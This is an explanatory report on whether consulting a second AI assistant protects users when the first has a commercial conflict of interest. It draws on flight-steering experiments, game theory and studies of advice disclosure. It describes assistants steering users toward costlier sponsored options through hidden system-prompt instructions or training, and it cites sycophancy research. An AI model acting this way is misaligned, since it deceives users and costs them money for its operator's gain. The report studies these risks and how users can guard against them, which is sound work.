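# Does a second AI opinion help when the first AI advisor has a conflict of interest?

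## How an AI advisor comes to have a conflict of interest

An advisor has a conflict of interest when the advisor, or whoever runs it, gains from advice that is worse for the person advised. A broker who earns more on one fund than on another has a conflict even if every recommendation is sound, because the term describes the broker's situation rather than their conduct. AI assistants such as ChatGPT are now in the same position, because people ask them what to buy and where to stay, and the companies that run them increasingly earn money from the sellers of things the assistants might recommend.

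When a human advisor has a conflict of interest, the two common remedies are disclosure and a second opinion. Disclosure means telling the person advised that the advisor has a conflict, and sometimes what it is. A second opinion is another advisor's answer to the same question. Researchers have found that both remedies can backfire with human advisors, so we shouldn't assume that they work with AI advisors. In this report, the first advisor is the one the user consults first, which has the conflict. The second advisor is the one the user consults as a check, and it may also have a conflict.

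The company that runs an assistant is its operator. Some operators, such as OpenAI, also built the underlying model, the trained system that produces the text. Others, such as a travel site, may rent a model from its developer. In both cases, the conflict of interest is the operator's, because the operator earns money and the model does not. The conflict affects users through any changes the operator makes to the answers.

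### A flight to Mumbai

Suppose a user asks a booking site's assistant for a flight from New York to Mumbai. Two economy tickets fit the request, both leaving the same afternoon with one stop. One costs about $600. The other costs about $1,350, and its airline pays the site a commission on each sale. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this case, with sponsored fares between $1,200 and $1,500 and unsponsored fares between $500 and $699.

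The $1,350 ticket is the sponsored option. A sponsored option is a product or service whose seller pays the assistant's operator for recommendations or sales. An advisor's steering rate is the share of cases in which it recommends a sponsored option that is worse for the user. An assistant that recommends the $1,350 ticket in 60 out of 100 conversations has a steering rate of 60%.

In one version of the test, Wu and colleagues told the models that the commission was 1, 10 or 20% of the ticket price. At 10%, the site earns $135 on the expensive ticket, while the user pays $750 more than necessary. Most of that extra money goes to the airline. Even with a small commission, steering users to expensive tickets can therefore cost them much more than it earns the operator.

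The example is deliberately simple: the tickets differ almost only in price, so anyone who sees both can tell which is better. Real travellers also weigh arrival times and baggage rules, and most advice is about options that are harder to compare than two seats on the same route.

### Where the operator can intervene

The deepest intervention is in training, when a developer adjusts a model by rewarding some answers over others. If the developer rewarded answers that favour sponsors, the preference would be stored in the model's numerical parameters, with no written instruction for a user or an auditor to find. Wu and colleagues mention this method, along with directly adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs, but tested neither. Users cannot detect such a preference because, as Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, they have no access to the training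 data or the evaluation procedures and cannot independently verify that a system is working in their interests.

An operator can create a conflict of interest much more cheaply with a system prompt than by training the model. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. In the flight test, one version read "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines", followed by three names. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), who repeated the test in *Just Ask for a Table*, call this a soft sponsorship cue, meaning an instruction to favor sponsors that leaves the model room to put the user first. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) had already described a version of ChatGPT whose prompts made it slip advertisements related to the topic into its replies. By adding retrieved documents to the model's input,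 the researchers could also advertise brands that were absent from the model's training data. An operator can do all of this with a rented model, without any say in how the developer trained it.

The operator also chooses which products to show the model. If the booking site leaves the $600 ticket off the list, the assistant can compare the remaining fares fairly and still recommend the one at $1,350, without any instruction to favour anyone. Some narrowing of this sort is ordinary business. Booking.com tells customers in *How we work* that it displays only providers that have a contract with it, and that those providers may also sell elsewhere. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds*, reported that ChatGPT's shopping feature was taking more of its picks from sources connected to product feeds, the data files in which shops list their goods. A feed need not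 involve payment for rank, but shops outside the feeds may find it harder to appear at all. If a user copies the first assistant's shortlist into a second assistant, the second assistant will judge a list that still lacks the $600 ticket.

Finally, the operator can leave the answer alone and sell the space beside it. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT's advertisements work this way, with a label and a visual break that let the user see which part a seller paid for. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, and auctions then fill the sponsored places. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing Sponsored Agents, which make the boundary between advertisement and advice less clear. A user who clicks on an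 advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertised business, and so gets a second source of advice from a business with a plain interest in the sale.

### What the operator stands to gain

*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author, describes a traveller wondering whether an assistant suggested a hotel chain because it was the best or because the chain pays for every mention. Payment per mention is only one possibility. Operators have at least four incentives that can conflict with the user's interests, and each affects advice differently.

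Advertising is now the most visible source of conflict of interest for AI advisors. OpenAI began showing ads to adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. By 31 August, the ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The higher tiers had no ads at launch, so two people could ask ChatGPT the same question and only one of them would face this conflict. OpenAI says that ads do not influence the answers, but it still has an incentive to make answers less complete, because users whose questions are fully answered have less reason to click on an ad.

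Commission ties the operator's income to a completed sale. OpenAI tried it with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying goods inside ChatGPT that it announced in late 2025 and retired in March 2026. Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*, report that the fee was 4% of each transaction and that merchants found it too high. Even when every seller pays the same percentage, the operator has a reason to prefer more expensive products. On the two Mumbai tickets, a 4% fee would yield $54 and $24, so the operator would earn $30 more from the expensive one even without a sponsor. Unequal rates add to this incentive. Hotels in Booking.com's Preferred Partner Program, for example, pay it a higher commission on each booking than other hotels do.

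An operator may also have its own products to promote. On 29 September 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reported the launch of an assistant that books trips, restaurants and concert tickets. Before the launch, a trade commentary in Hospitality Today, *The third life of Lola, and what Booking Holdings just admitted*, said that Lola would offer Booking's own brands plus selected partners such as the ticket seller SeatGeek, and warned hotels that anything else would not appear in its answers. If a room is cheaper on the hotel's own website, Lola's operator gains nothing by mentioning it. No outside sponsor pays for this kind of preference, so a rule that requires companies to disclose sponsorship might not cover it.

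The remaining incentive is to keep people engaged, since a returning user sees more advertisements and is more likely to keep a subscription. Lange argues that commercial assistants can have a conflict of loyalty wherever measures of engagement, retention or satisfaction shape how a company tunes them. This argument describes a pressure across the industry and doesn't establish that any particular product has the conflict. The terms OpenAI published in February 2026 show the value of continued use to an operator, since they let free users opt out of advertisements if they accept fewer free messages a day. The incentive to keep people engaged favours answers they enjoy, and Lange cites research that found sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to be a systematic feature of assistants trained on human ratings. A traveller who already likes the sound of the $1,350 airline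 might therefore hear that it is an excellent choice, even though nobody has paid for the recommendation.

### How an AI advisor differs from a human one

Nearly everything known about disclosure and second opinions comes from studies of human advisors, and an AI advisor differs from a financial advisor or a doctor in several ways that could change the results.

A human advisor often knows, or can guess, that the client will ask someone else, and may adjust the advice in anticipation. A model works only from the text it receives, so its answer cannot be affected by the user later taking the question to another assistant. But the company that operates the model can learn from surveys or sales figures that many of its customers compare answers, and can rewrite the system prompt in response. The strategic behaviour that economists study in advisors may therefore persist, with the company adjusting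 the advice over weeks instead of minutes.

A model also has no client relationship to protect in the ordinary sense. A broker caught recommending a bad fund has to face the client, and may lose the client and perhaps a licence. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is the operator's wish to keep its users, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge limits how far a platform can push. Lange holds that the company does owe users something like a professional's duty. On this view, an assistant built to appear attentive and helpful invites reliance, and a company that invites reliance takes on fiduciary obligations, the legal and moral duties of someone trusted to act for another person. Lange also notes that users are in a weaker position than patients. A doctor or a teacher cannot set and revise the terms of the relationship alone, whereas a developer designs the system, defines the terms through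 that design and keeps authority over both. The argument is meant for extended use, so it fits a general assistant that someone has consulted for months better than a booking site's chatbot that a traveller uses once.

AI advisors also differ from human ones in scale. A brokerage can offer its staff a bonus for selling a certain fund, but some of them will ignore it, so a client has some chance of meeting an honest one. With an AI assistant, an operator can use one line in a system prompt to add the same instruction to every conversation it chooses. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* of 21 October 2026. Asking the same assistant again is a poor substitute for asking elsewhere, because the instruction stays the same even if the wording of the reply changes. This uniformity also helps outside investigators. Wu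 and colleagues ran each combination of model and customer type 100 times, which no one could do with a human travel agent.

A second opinion is also easier to get from an AI than from a doctor. A second medical opinion takes an appointment and often a fee, and many patients feel awkward about seeming to doubt their doctor. A user can paste a question into a rival model, meaning one made and run by a different company, and read its answer within seconds without offending anyone. But awkwardness and expense are not the only things that limit second opinions among people, so AI has not solved the whole problem by removing them.

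### What a second opinion has to get past

Whether the check protects the user depends on three questions, and the flight to Mumbai shows how each can go wrong.

A second advisor may share the first one's conflict of interest, even if it comes from another company. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* lists advertising in Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus, as well as advertising experiments at the search company Perplexity. If both operators take money from the airline that charges $1,350, both assistants may recommend it, and the user will read their agreement as confirmation. If the operators have different sponsors, the user may get two different expensive recommendations, and the disagreement is a reason to keep looking.

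A second AI advisor may share the first one's errors. Even an advisor with no conflict of interest can be wrong, for instance by missing the $600 ticket because its fare data are out of date. Advisors have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same questions more often than they would by chance. Suppose each of two assistants misses the cheapest fare in one case out of ten. If the misses are independent, both assistants fail together in about one case out of a hundred. If the misses always coincide, both fail in one case out of ten, and consulting the second makes the user more confident without catching any of the first one's misses. For models that learned from much the same text, or that search the same listings, the rate of joint failure could be anywhere between those two figures.

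When two AI advisors quote different airfares, the user can usually tell which to believe by checking the price on the airline's website. A user who needs advice about a pension or a course of treatment has no such website to check, and may not know enough to reliably pick the better of two fluent, well-argued answers.

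## What theories of strategic advice predict about a second advisor

Economists have modelled conflicted advice for more than forty years, mostly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In these models, an advisor knows something that the client does not and would profit if the client acted on a distorted version of it. The models predict equilibria, which are patterns of advice and response in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Whether a second advisor helps in equilibrium depends mainly on whose interests the two advisors serve and whether the client can check their claims.

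### One advisor and a claim nobody can check

Economists call advice cheap talk when the advisor faces no penalty for lying and the client cannot verify the claim. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that an advisor with a known bias can convey some information this way, but only vaguely.

Suppose a traveller asks a booking site's assistant how much to spend on a hotel. As far as the traveller knows, the right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The assistant has the data to work out the right amount, but its operator wants the traveller to spend $100 more. The traveller and the operator each have a loss equal to the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount they want spent. If the dollar amounts are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the textbook case with a bias of 0.1.

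If the traveller believed every figure, the operator would have the assistant add $100. A traveller who knew this would subtract $100, so the operator would have a reason to add $200, and so on. This is strategic exaggeration, in which an advisor inflates advice further because it expects the client to discount it. Exact figures therefore give the traveller no credible information, but a rough answer such as "modest" or "generous" still can.

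Let *a* be the cut-off between the two answers. A traveller who hears "modest" spends the middle of the lower range, *a*/2, and one who hears "generous" spends the middle of the upper range, (1 + *a*)/2. The answers are believable only if the operator has no reason to misreport on either side of the cut-off. When the right amount is exactly *a*, the operator's preferred spending, *a* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses. Solving for *a* gives 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. The cut-off is then $300, and the traveller spends $150 on hearing "modest" and $650 on hearing "generous". When the right amount is $300, the operator prefers $400, which is $250 from either response.

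A third answer would not be credible because, by the same reasoning, each range has to be $400 wider than the one below it. Three ranges would need more than $1,200, and only $1,000 is available. The two vague answers still cut the traveller's typical error (the root mean square) from $289 to $176. "Modest" is the more precise answer because it covers a range of $300 instead of $700. The client can learn more from advice that goes against the advisor's interest.

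### Two advisors, with the same bias or opposite ones

*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines whether a client in this position does better by consulting two experts in turn. In the model, both experts know the truth but cannot prove it, the client knows both experts' biases, and the second expert hears the first one's advice before speaking.

When two experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting the less biased one alone. Suppose the traveller takes the first site's answer to a second booking site, whose operator would like customers to overspend by $200. The second site's advice is of little use even alone, with a cut-off of $100 and a typical error of $247. It adds nothing to the first site's advice, because an exaggeration that suits the first operator also suits the second, and neither has a reason to expose it. A traveller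 who began with the second site would gain from asking the first, which is less biased, but would do just as well by asking only the first.

The second opinion could instead come from an employer's travel tool, whose operator earns a share of whatever the company saves and would like the traveller to spend $100 too little. An inflated figure from the booking site costs this operator money, so the operator has a reason to challenge it. Krishna and Morgan found that consulting both experts is always beneficial when their biases are opposite. The whole truth can come out in a longer debate in which the experts may rebut each other, but not in one round, because the travel tool's operator would also gain by challenging an honest figure. A user can approximate such a debate by pasting each assistant's answer into the other.

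The bleak result for advisors with the same bias depends on the second one hearing the first, but someone comparing chatbots may type the same question into each, so neither sees the other's answer. Suppose the traveller asks both booking sites separately and always acts on the lower figure. If one site tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the traveller will ignore the higher number. Honesty by both sites is then an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because both sites have to know the right amount exactly and each operator has to expect honesty from the other. If both add $100, the lower figure is $100 too high, and both operators do better than they would with honest advice.

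### Claims that the user can check

Cheap talk is a reasonable model of a statement such as "this hotel is worth the extra money". It fits the flight to Mumbai less well, because anyone can look up a fare. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end is verifiable disclosure, in which an advisor can withhold information but cannot lie. Most advice from an AI assistant falls between the two, because the user can check a ticket's price but not the judgement that the ticket is the best choice.

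Even a single conflicted advisor can be forced to reveal what it knows when its claims are verifiable. Suppose a site can show or omit a hotel's inspection score, from 1 to 5, but cannot alter it. It will show a 5. Guests who see no score will then assume that it is 4 at most, so the site does better to show a 4 as well. The same argument applies to a 3 and then a 2, until a missing score can only mean a 1. This works if guests know that the score exists and that the site has it. An operator that leaves the $600 ticket off its list relies on customers not knowing what is missing.

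Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 how competition between advisors can make up for such ignorance. A sophisticated client who knows the advisor's interests may learn everything from one advisor and not need a second. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated client, but it can work if the advisors' interests are sufficiently opposed. A rival site that earns its commission on the $600 ticket will show it, so the traveller doesn't have to work out why the first site left it out. If both sites earn more from expensive tickets, both may leave out the $600 one.

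### How the prospect of a check affects the first advisor

The discussion so far has assumed that the first advisor's conflict of interest doesn't change and that a second opinion helps only the person who asks for it. The possibility of a second opinion might also make the first advisor more honest, which would protect users who never check. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, studied this effect in markets where the seller also diagnoses the problem, such as car repair.

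Liu and Moriya (2025), in *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, describe a puzzling insight from Wolinsky's work. If customers expect every expert to be honest, they have no reason to spend even a little money or effort on a second opinion. But if nobody gets a second opinion, every expert gains by recommending the expensive treatment. By this argument, universal honesty cannot last if a second opinion takes any money or effort, even the few seconds needed to ask another AI.

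Liu and Moriya's solution is that people also shop around for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as a doctor's manner or an investment adviser's philosophy. Suppose a good fit is worth anything from $0 to $100 to a customer, with every value equally likely, and another visit costs $2. Customers will keep looking until they find a fit worth at least $80, so four in five will leave the first expert. If a visit costs $32, the threshold falls to $20 and only one in five will leave. An expert who recommends unnecessary work therefore risks being exposed by customers who were only looking for someone they liked better. The expert stays honest if searching is cheap enough and the extra profit from cheating is not too large.

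Better matching between customers and experts can make advice worse. Liu and Moriya showed that if a platform screens out poorly matched experts, customers are more often satisfied with the first one they meet, so they search less and expose less cheating. The same could happen with an AI assistant that adapts to its user's tastes, since a satisfied user has less reason to consult another.

A second opinion can also affect how much care an advisor takes. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model (*Second Opinions and Price Competition*, 2003), finding out what the client needs takes costly effort that the client cannot observe. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (*Reveal it or conceal it*, 2020) explain that clients can still induce this effort by searching until two recommendations match. The model has infinitely many possible problems and treatments, so two experts who guess will never give the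 same answer, and an expert who wants the job has to do the diagnosis.

Pesendorfer and Wolinsky found, however, that price competition weakens this incentive. This may be because an expert who has to undercut rivals earns less from winning the client, and so has less reason to put effort into the diagnosis. In their model, limiting price competition makes the market work better overall. In a 1998 version of the paper, they reported that in some cases the market broke down completely, leaving no gains from trade. Baumann and Rasch (2024), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, found that when experts can misdiagnose minor problems, more frequent fraud may offset an improvement in their accuracy.

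Agreement is good evidence of care only when careless advisors would probably have disagreed. The matching test is therefore weaker with AI advisors than in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model, because two AIs' guesses can easily coincide. If both have learned from thousands of pages about the same famous hotel chain, both may name it without searching for anything better.

### Competition between AI providers

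Another family of models, called Bayesian persuasion, assumes that the advisor commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. This assumption suits a deployed assistant, since the company fixes the model and its instructions before the user arrives. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica extended the theory to several persuaders and found that competition between them cannot reduce the information revealed. If two advisors both disclose everything, neither can hide anything by changing its own rule, so full disclosure is an equilibrium. But there may be other equilibria in which both advisors hide the same thing.

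Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, identified a condition under which every equilibrium is good for the user. They describe each party's preferences with a utility function, which gives every combination of choice and circumstances a score. The condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utility functions comes close to the user's own. In symbols, there must be weights *w*ᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

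|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every choice and every state of the world, where *u* is the user's utility, *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the providers' utilities and ε is the largest error. No single provider has to share the user's aims. In the researchers' example, a doctor consults several medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every model favours good treatment but leans towards its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies have a model, the leanings cancel out and the average of the models' preferences is the doctor's own.

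Collina and colleagues also give a courtroom example. A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor scores only if the judge convicts, getting 2 if the defendant is guilty and 1 if innocent. The defence lawyer scores only if the judge acquits, getting 2 if the defendant is innocent and 1 if guilty. The lawyers' scores always add up to the judge's, so the condition holds exactly.

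Suppose first that each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the odds alone. The defence lawyer describes all of the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. When the judge hears "innocent", the odds of guilt are therefore even, and the judge is just willing to acquit. The judge's average score is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. The judge would also score 5/3 by convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer, so in this case the two opinions don't improve the judge's score.

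Once the lawyers take each other into account, this arrangement no longer holds. The prosecutor reveals everything, because doing so raises their average score from 2/3 to 4/3. The general proof works similarly, because whenever the user does worse than possible, the weighted total of the advisors' scores is also lower than possible, so at least one advisor would gain by telling the truth. Collina and colleagues proved that in every equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned advisor, provided that such an advisor could have taught the user the best choice.

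How closely the condition is met depends on the kind of commercial conflict. Suppose ten operators want the best flight for the user, except that each values its own sponsor's ticket at $200 more than it is worth to the user. If the sponsors are all different, the average of the ten overvalues each sponsored ticket by only $20, and the theorem limits the user's loss to $20. If all ten have the same sponsor, the average overvalues that ticket by the full $200. The same problem arises when every operator earns a percentage of the price, since no weighting of their preferences removes the bias towards expensive tickets. When all providers share a bias, adding more of them leaves the user in a position closer to having a single misaligned advisor. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) analyses that case as a complement to the work of Collina and colleagues.

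The condition can also hold when developers try to serve the user but err in random directions, because independent errors tend to average out, though this may take many models. With ten possible choices and ten possible states of the world, the researchers' formula shows that 415 independent models would be enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough, but only a handful of companies run widely used assistants, and their errors may not be independent.

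Collina and colleagues gave one model 100 differently worded prompts and tested how well an average of the resulting versions could approximate a person's preferences. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single version on ethical judgements, and over 70% less on film ratings. A simple average did worse than the best single version on film ratings. None of the 100 versions had a sponsor, so the experiment is better evidence for the case where advisors make random errors than for the case where they have commercial motives. The researchers also simulated competition between up to six providers with conflicting aims. In most cases, adding a second provider produced a significant gain for the user.

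The theorem assumes that the user knows how each assistant behaves and draws the correct conclusions from everything the assistants report. Collina and colleagues suggest that users learn this behavior from an assistant's past responses, but an operator can change a hidden system prompt overnight. The theorem also assumes that the providers reach an equilibrium of a game that the researchers themselves call highly complex. The same limit on losses holds with fewer assumptions if the user tests all the assistants and then relies only on the best one. An employer choosing an assistant for its staff could run such a test, but few individual travellers would.

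### What two opinions are worth when both advisors may steer

A simpler calculation drops the strategy and takes the advisors' behaviour as given. Let *p* be the first advisor's steering rate and *q* the second's, and let *r* be the correlation between them: zero if they steer independently, and positive if they tend to steer in the same cases. The chance that both steer is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

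Suppose the first advisor steers in 50% of cases and the second in 37%. If they are independent, both steer in 18.5% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they share some sponsors, this rises to 30.6%. When both steer, the user sees no good recommendation and chooses badly. When only one steers, the user has to decide which to believe. The table compares consulting both advisors with always following the second, assuming that the user makes this decision correctly 70% of the time.

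| Second advisor | Both steer | Only one steers | Bad choices using both | Bad choices using the second alone | Accuracy needed to beat the second alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers in 37% of cases, independent | 18.5% | 50.0% | 33.5% | 37% | 63% |
| Steers in 37% of cases, correlation 0.5 | 30.6% | 25.9% | 38.3% | 37% | 75% |
| Steers in 5% of cases, independent | 2.5% | 50.0% | 17.5% | 5% | 95% |

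In all three cases, the user does better with both advisors than with the first alone, which would lead to bad choices 50% of the time. Using both is better than using the second alone only in the first case, by 3.5 percentage points. The correlation reverses that small advantage. When the second advisor steers in only 5% of cases, comparing the two answers leads to more than three times as many bad choices as following the second alone, because the user sometimes sides with the first advisor when the second is right.

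Knowing which advisor to believe matters about as much as having a second opinion. With the independent advisor that steers in 37% of cases, a user who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would choose badly 43.5% of the time, the average of the two advisors' steering rates. A user who settled 70% of disagreements correctly would choose badly 33.5% of the time, and one who settled all of them correctly would still do so 18.5% of the time. When the user cannot check the answer, the most useful clue may be which advisor has a conflict of interest.

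## Experiments on human advisors who disclose a conflict of interest

Clients usually learn about an advisor's conflict of interest through disclosure. Regulators in finance and medicine rely on disclosure because, in principle, a client who knows about a commission can discount the advice. Psychologists and economists have tested this reasoning in laboratory experiments since 2005, and in several of them clients did worse when they knew about the conflict than when they didn't.

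### The coin-jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the first and best-known test, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full procedure and results. In the experiment, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students each played either an advisor or an estimator for six rounds. In each round, the estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins. The advisors examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away and received one advisor's written suggestion.

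An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, and less for larger errors, down to nothing if the guess was off by more than $5. Advisors in the control group were on the same pay scale, so they earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other advisors had a conflict of interest, because they earned $1 if the guess was slightly too high and more as it rose, reaching $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. For some of these advisors, the form with the suggestion also included a note in large bold type that the advisor's pay depended on how high the estimator's guess was.

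Every advisor also gave the researchers a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers could therefore compare what advisors believed with what they told the estimators.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Exaggeration (suggestion minus private estimate) | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
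| Gap between suggestion and estimator's guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

(The rows don't subtract exactly, partly because a few answers are missing.)

Advisors exaggerated more than twice as much when their conflict was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who didn't, but the advice was $4 higher. Disclosure lowered estimators' earnings by 21% and raised advisors' earnings by 24%.

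The increases in exaggeration and in the estimators' errors were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large. The increase in discounting was not significant, and the changes in earnings fell just short of significance. Even advisors with no conflict undervalued the jars by about $2.50 on average, so an inflated suggestion could be closer to the truth than an honest one, and discounting it could make a guess worse. When Cain recalculated the earnings as if the unconflicted advisors' average estimates were the true values, both changes in earnings became significant.

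The main study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, avoided this problem by using houses near the campus that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. According to Cain's dissertation, 261 people took part, each client kept the same advisor for all four houses, and advisors copied out the disclosure by hand. Advisors exaggerated by $31,351 on average when their conflict was undisclosed and by $51,562 when they disclosed it. Disclosure also led clients to take more off the suggested price, $25,609 instead of $11,216. This time the extra discounting was significant and tended to bring clients closer to the truth, but it was still too small. Clients earned $0.87 per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it, compared with $1.86 when the advisor had no conflict. Advisors earned slightly more with disclosure, but the difference was not significant.

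### Why disclosure made the advice worse

Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisors exaggerate to offset the client's discounting of their advice. The other is moral licensing, in which people feel freer to act selfishly after doing something that seems honest. An advisor who has disclosed a conflict may feel that the client has had fair warning.

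The 2011 paper tested the two explanations separately, and *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises the results. In the study of strategy, many of the advisors who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group made it less biased because they expected clients who knew about the conflict to dismiss an obvious exaggeration. A strategic advisor may therefore exaggerate either more or less after disclosure. In the study of licensing, participants judged it less unethical to mislead a client if the advisor had disclosed the conflict first. This fits the licensing explanation, but it shows what people think is acceptable and doesn't establish that guilt had held advisors back.

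The evidence for moral licensing in general now looks much weaker than it did in 2005. In *Moral Licensing* (2024), Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues repeated a random selection of published experiments with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. Don Moore, who worked on the coin-jar experiment, was one of the researchers. Licensing appeared in 73% of the 25 original findings but only 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite, with people who had behaved well continuing to do so, and the rest showed no effect.

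These replications all took place online, which may matter. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments and found a substantial effect when other people observed the participants, but almost none when nobody did. None of the procedures that Donnelly and colleagues list involved disclosing a conflict of interest, so the replications don't directly contradict the coin-jar result, but they do make moral licensing a less certain explanation for it. There is stronger evidence that disclosure can make advice worse than there is for why it does.

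### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also harm clients when the advice stays the same. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) ran six experiments with 1,170 people, most of them members of the public who came aboard a research truck in Pittsburgh. Each client chose between two lotteries, A and B, with prizes decided by a die roll. In a pilot study for the first experiment, people were willing to pay about $30 on average for A and $10.50 for B. An advisor with a conflict of interest got a turn at a lottery only if the client chose B. The client could see every prize in both lotteries and made the choice in front of the advisor.

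When the advisor had no conflict, 93% of clients chose A, the better of two lotteries. When the advisor had a conflict but did not disclose it, 42% chose B, the worse lottery. When the advisor disclosed the conflict in a handwritten statement, 76% chose B. Among clients whose advisor recommended B, those who received the disclosure trusted the advice less (2.86 out of 5, compared with 3.35) but felt more uncomfortable turning it down (3.14, compared with 2.57).

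Loewenstein and colleagues describe two sources of this discomfort. A client who knows what the advisor stands to gain may hear the disclosure as a request for help, like a beggar's. The client may also worry that refusing the advice will look like an accusation of corruption. The later experiments changed the conditions to see what would relieve the pressure.

| What the experiment tested | Chose the worse lottery after the advisor disclosed in person | Comparison |
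|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | 76% | 42% with no disclosure |
| 2. Larger prizes | 75% | 30% with no disclosure |
| 3. Disclosure by someone else | 75% | 53% when the researchers disclosed the conflict in a note |
| 4. Whether the advisor knew about the note | 77% | 60% if the advisor knew, 43% if not |
| 5. Choosing in private | 42% | 12% with no disclosure |
| 5. Choosing in front of the advisor, then reconsidering alone | 71% at first, 41% finally | 21% with no disclosure |
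| 6. A prize that only the advisor knew about | 82% | 55% with no disclosure |

In the third and fourth experiments, clients trusted the advice about equally whether the advisor or the researchers disclosed the conflict, but who disclosed it affected how hard clients found it to say no. Choosing in private helped, but disclosure still raised the share who took the worse lottery from 12% to 42%. The choice was not fully private, because the advisor would learn it days later by receiving a voucher or not.

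Relieving the pressure didn't make disclosure an effective warning. When the disclosure came in a note the advisor didn't know about, 43% of clients still chose the worse lottery, compared with 42% without disclosure in the first experiment. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used slightly different prizes.

The first experiment also found a hint of moral licensing. Advisors whose clients had chosen B could then pick either lottery for themselves. Of those who had disclosed their conflict, 62% took the better lottery, compared with 33% of those who hadn't. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisors who hadn't disclosed took the worse lottery to persuade themselves that they hadn't misled anyone. The difference was smaller and not significant in the second experiment. Disclosure didn't significantly increase the share of advisors who recommended the worse lottery in either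 experiment.

### When disclosure does no harm, or helps

In the experiments described so far, advisors could not refuse the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested the effect of letting them refuse it. Their advisors knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while the clients saw only one small corner. A client earned $5 for a guess within 10 of the right number, and the advisor earned up to $10 if the guess was too high. When advisors had to accept the conflict, disclosure backfired as it had with the coin jars. With disclosure, the advisors' average suggestion rose from 29 dots too high to 92, and the clients' average guess rose from 14 too high to 100.

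In a second experiment, advisors could instead choose to earn $5 if the client's guess was accurate. The share of advisors who took the conflicted pay was 63% when clients would not find out about the choice and 33% when they would. As a result, disclosure reduced the average suggestion from 62 dots too high to 8 dots too high, and clients' average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73. Refusing the conflict cost advisors money on average, and 74% of those who refused gave only ethical reasons. Among advisors who accepted the conflict, disclosure did not make the advice significantly worse.

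In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisors, 39% accepted the conflict of interest when there was no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory, and 23% when it was voluntary but clients would hear if an advisor had declined to disclose. Disclosure rules may therefore do more good by discouraging advisors from accepting conflicts than by warning clients about them.

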